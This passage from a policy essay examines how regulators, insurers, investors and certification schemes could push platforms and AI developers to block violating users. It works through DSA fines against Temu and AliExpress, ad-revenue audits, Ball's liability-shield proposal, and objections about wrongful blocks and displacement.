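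The European Commission's case against Temu shows how regulators can check a company's account of itself. Temu based its 2024 risk assessment on general information about online shopping, according to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). An independent testing organization then bought products on the site for the Commission. A very high percentage of the chargers it selected failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys were dangerous. The Commission fined Temu for underestimating these risks in its assessment.

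AliExpress relied on a single indicator that didn't capture whether banned products kept reappearing, according to the EU documentation center at cde.ual.es. The company also overestimated how well its detection system worked, had too few moderators, and left shops active after sanctioning them.

An outside tester could estimate the share of Meta's ad revenue that comes from violating ads for about $20,000. The tester would review 2,000 ads drawn at random in proportion to what advertisers paid for them, spending half an hour on each at $20 an hour. If the true share were 10%, the estimate would be within about 1.3 percentage points of it 95% of the time. The tester would have to draw the sample directly from Meta's billing records, so that cleaning up public search results, as Meta's staff did in Japan, wouldn't affect the estimate.

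Measuring misuse of a chatbot is harder because conversations are private. Auditors could use a language model to classify them, as OpenAI did in its usage study, and check the model's accuracy on conversations from users who had agreed to review, though few of those users would be violators.

Audits also have to cover the right products. Vergnolle argues that large platforms have too much freedom to choose which services their risk reports include, and wants the Commission to define which related systems count. Otherwise a company could report a low violating share for its social network and leave out the chatbot attached to it. Under the AI Act, a provider of a general-purpose model can at least face the 3% fine just for giving the Commission misleading information.

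### Insurers, investors and business customers

Insurance turns an uncertain future liability into a yearly bill. An insurer that expects to pay for the damage violators do would charge a lax company more. If the premium rose with the share of users who are violators, each violator the company kept would add to its bill, but the insurer has to be able to observe that share. With a fixed premium, insurance weakens the company's incentive to block violators. In the running example, where r is $100 and g is $50, a company that bears $250 per violator blocks a user once it is 50% certain that the user is a violator. If an insurer covers 90% of that cost, the company bears $25 and keeps even users it is sure are violators, until the premium goes up.

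Insurance also can't create a cost where the law imposes none, and heavy liability can drive insurers away. Ball recalls the American insurance crisis of the 1980s, when vaccine makers, aircraft manufacturers, day care centers and towns struggled to buy coverage because insurers couldn't predict what courts would award.

Investors share the profits from violators, so most will object only if they expect the costs to be greater, as OpenAI's investors apparently did over erotica. Disclosing the share of revenue that comes from violators would help investors judge those costs, but it wouldn't make them care about harm to strangers that doesn't cost the company money.

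Business customers have more leverage because they can take their money elsewhere. A bank or a government agency could require a chatbot supplier to publish its enforcement record as a condition of a contract. This raises D for a company with many such customers, like Anthropic, but barely raises it for one that sells mostly to violators. However, most business buyers have little reason to ask about other customers' misuse.

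A government safety standard can bind even a firm whose customers want forbidden output because, unlike market pressure, it doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to pay for safety. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level below what firms already do changes nothing, while a higher one increases safety investment. But the model assumes perfect enforcement, and Tsoy warns that a very strict standard could lead firms to stop using AI or make the provider leave the market. Subsidies for safety training would avoid the loss of profit that a strict standard causes, but taxpayers would pay for them.

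### Certification in return for a liability shield

Ball instead proposes that a government commission license several private organizations to write safety standards for developers of the most advanced AI models. Developers could choose to join one of these organizations and undergo a yearly audit. In exchange, a certified developer could not be sued for injuries or property losses that result from other people's misuse of its models. The developer would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, and its certifier could withdraw it if the developer broke the standards.

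Ball defends the shield by comparing AI to other basic technologies. Someone defrauded over the telephone can't sue the phone company, and nobody sues an electricity supplier because a customer misused its power. Intelligence has even more uses, so a developer liable for every misuse would be responsible for almost anything people do. Ball also expects victims to sue whichever company has the most money. The agent Manus, for example, came from a Chinese startup and ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a firm had caused harm with it, Ball thinks Anthropic would have been the easiest target, whatever its share of the blame.

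The comparison with telephones fits developers of open-weight models better than companies that run chatbots on their own servers. A phone company doesn't listen to its customers' calls, but a company that hosts a chatbot can scan requests, and Ball includes such monitoring among the safeguards he wants developers to adopt. Developers of open-weight models can't see what people do with a copy on their own computers, and Ball points out that almost any liability rule would hold these developers responsible no matter how careful they had been.

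The shield's effect on blocking decisions depends on how much of the borne cost comes from lawsuits by victims. Suppose a violator costs a developer $200 in lawsuits and $50 in regulatory fines and lost customers. With the same r and g as before, the developer blocks at 50% certainty. The shield removes the $200, leaving a borne cost of $50, which is below the $100 margin, so the developer keeps even users it is certain are violators. To prevent this, the certifier would have to write an enforcement threshold into its standards and check that the developer applied it.

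Withdrawing the shield might not be much of a penalty if it affects only future harm. A developer that kept 10,000 such violators a year would earn $500,000 a year from them after its other costs. If the certifier withdrew the shield after two years, the developer could start blocking violators and keep the $1 million it had earned. Ball doesn't specify whether a withdrawal would apply to harm already done. If it did, the developer would owe $200 for each of 20,000 violators, or $4 million. The exception for gross negligence would make developers liable for past harm in the worst cases, but it might not apply to one that was merely lenient.

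Ball also worries that developers would choose the most lenient certifier. He answers that the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's license, which would remove the shield from all its clients and so give developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers. But this would also punish careful clients, so the commission might hesitate to do it, especially if one certifier covered most of the industry.

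The shield would not affect many of the existing lawsuits. It covers neither consumer protection law, on which Virginia and Oregon rely in the Grok cases, nor harm that doesn't come from misuse. The families suing Character.AI would have a good argument that a teenager who chats with a companion app isn't misusing it. People who don't use the service would be most likely to lose their claims, such as a woman whose photograph a Grok user altered to undress her. She could still argue that xAI had been reckless, given the warnings from X's safety staff, but she would have to prove it.

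Ball offers weaker versions, including a shield only for incidents below a threshold such as $500 million in property damage. This would preserve liability for catastrophes but do little to preserve it for fraud, where thousands of victims each lose a modest sum and no single incident approaches the limit. Another version would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care and let victims try to prove otherwise. That would preserve more of the incentive, since a developer that ignored its own warnings could still lose in court.

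Where victims can rarely win in court, they lose little by giving up the right to sue, and a good certifier might require more of developers than courts ever did. Replacing lawsuits with certification therefore makes the least sense for the kinds of harm where lawsuits have worked. Developers with the most misuse also gain the most from joining, so the certifiers' first clients could well be the companies that most need strict standards.

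### Objections to strong liability

Strong liability can lead companies to block innocent people. In the earlier example, a company that bore all of a fraudster's damage had a threshold of 1.5%, and among accounts at that threshold it would block about 66 innocent customers for every violator. The remedy is to make companies pay for wrongful blocks too, by letting customers appeal and compensating those who win. If each wrongful block cost the company $1,000, the threshold would rise to 10%. Cheap identity checks would also help.

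Liability may also hurt small companies, which can't spread the cost of compliance over many customers. According to Pinsent Masons, Ofcom has recommended that companies with less than £10 million in revenue from British users be exempt from the fees that fund its online safety work. But exempting small companies from liability would also exempt nudify sites and many companion apps. Damages in proportion to harm are fairer to a small company than a fixed compliance burden, because a company with few violators owes little. But a single large judgment could bankrupt a small company, and a company with nothing to lose isn't deterred by a judgment it can't pay. Suppliers such as hosts and app stores can pay, so making them liable would reach some companies that regulators can't, though the suppliers would pass part of the cost on in their fees.

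Displacement is the hardest objection to answer, because blocked users can move to foreign services or to open-weight models on their own computers, where no company monitors their use. The best measurement comes from American age-check laws for pornography, under which only about half of the viewing hours that compliant sites lost moved to other sites. Scammers may be more persistent than viewers because they earn money from their activity, but having to use a rival that is harder to find or less capable still makes fraud more expensive. Displacement reduces the benefit of blocking without eliminating it, and there is less displacement when the law covers all the large services at once.
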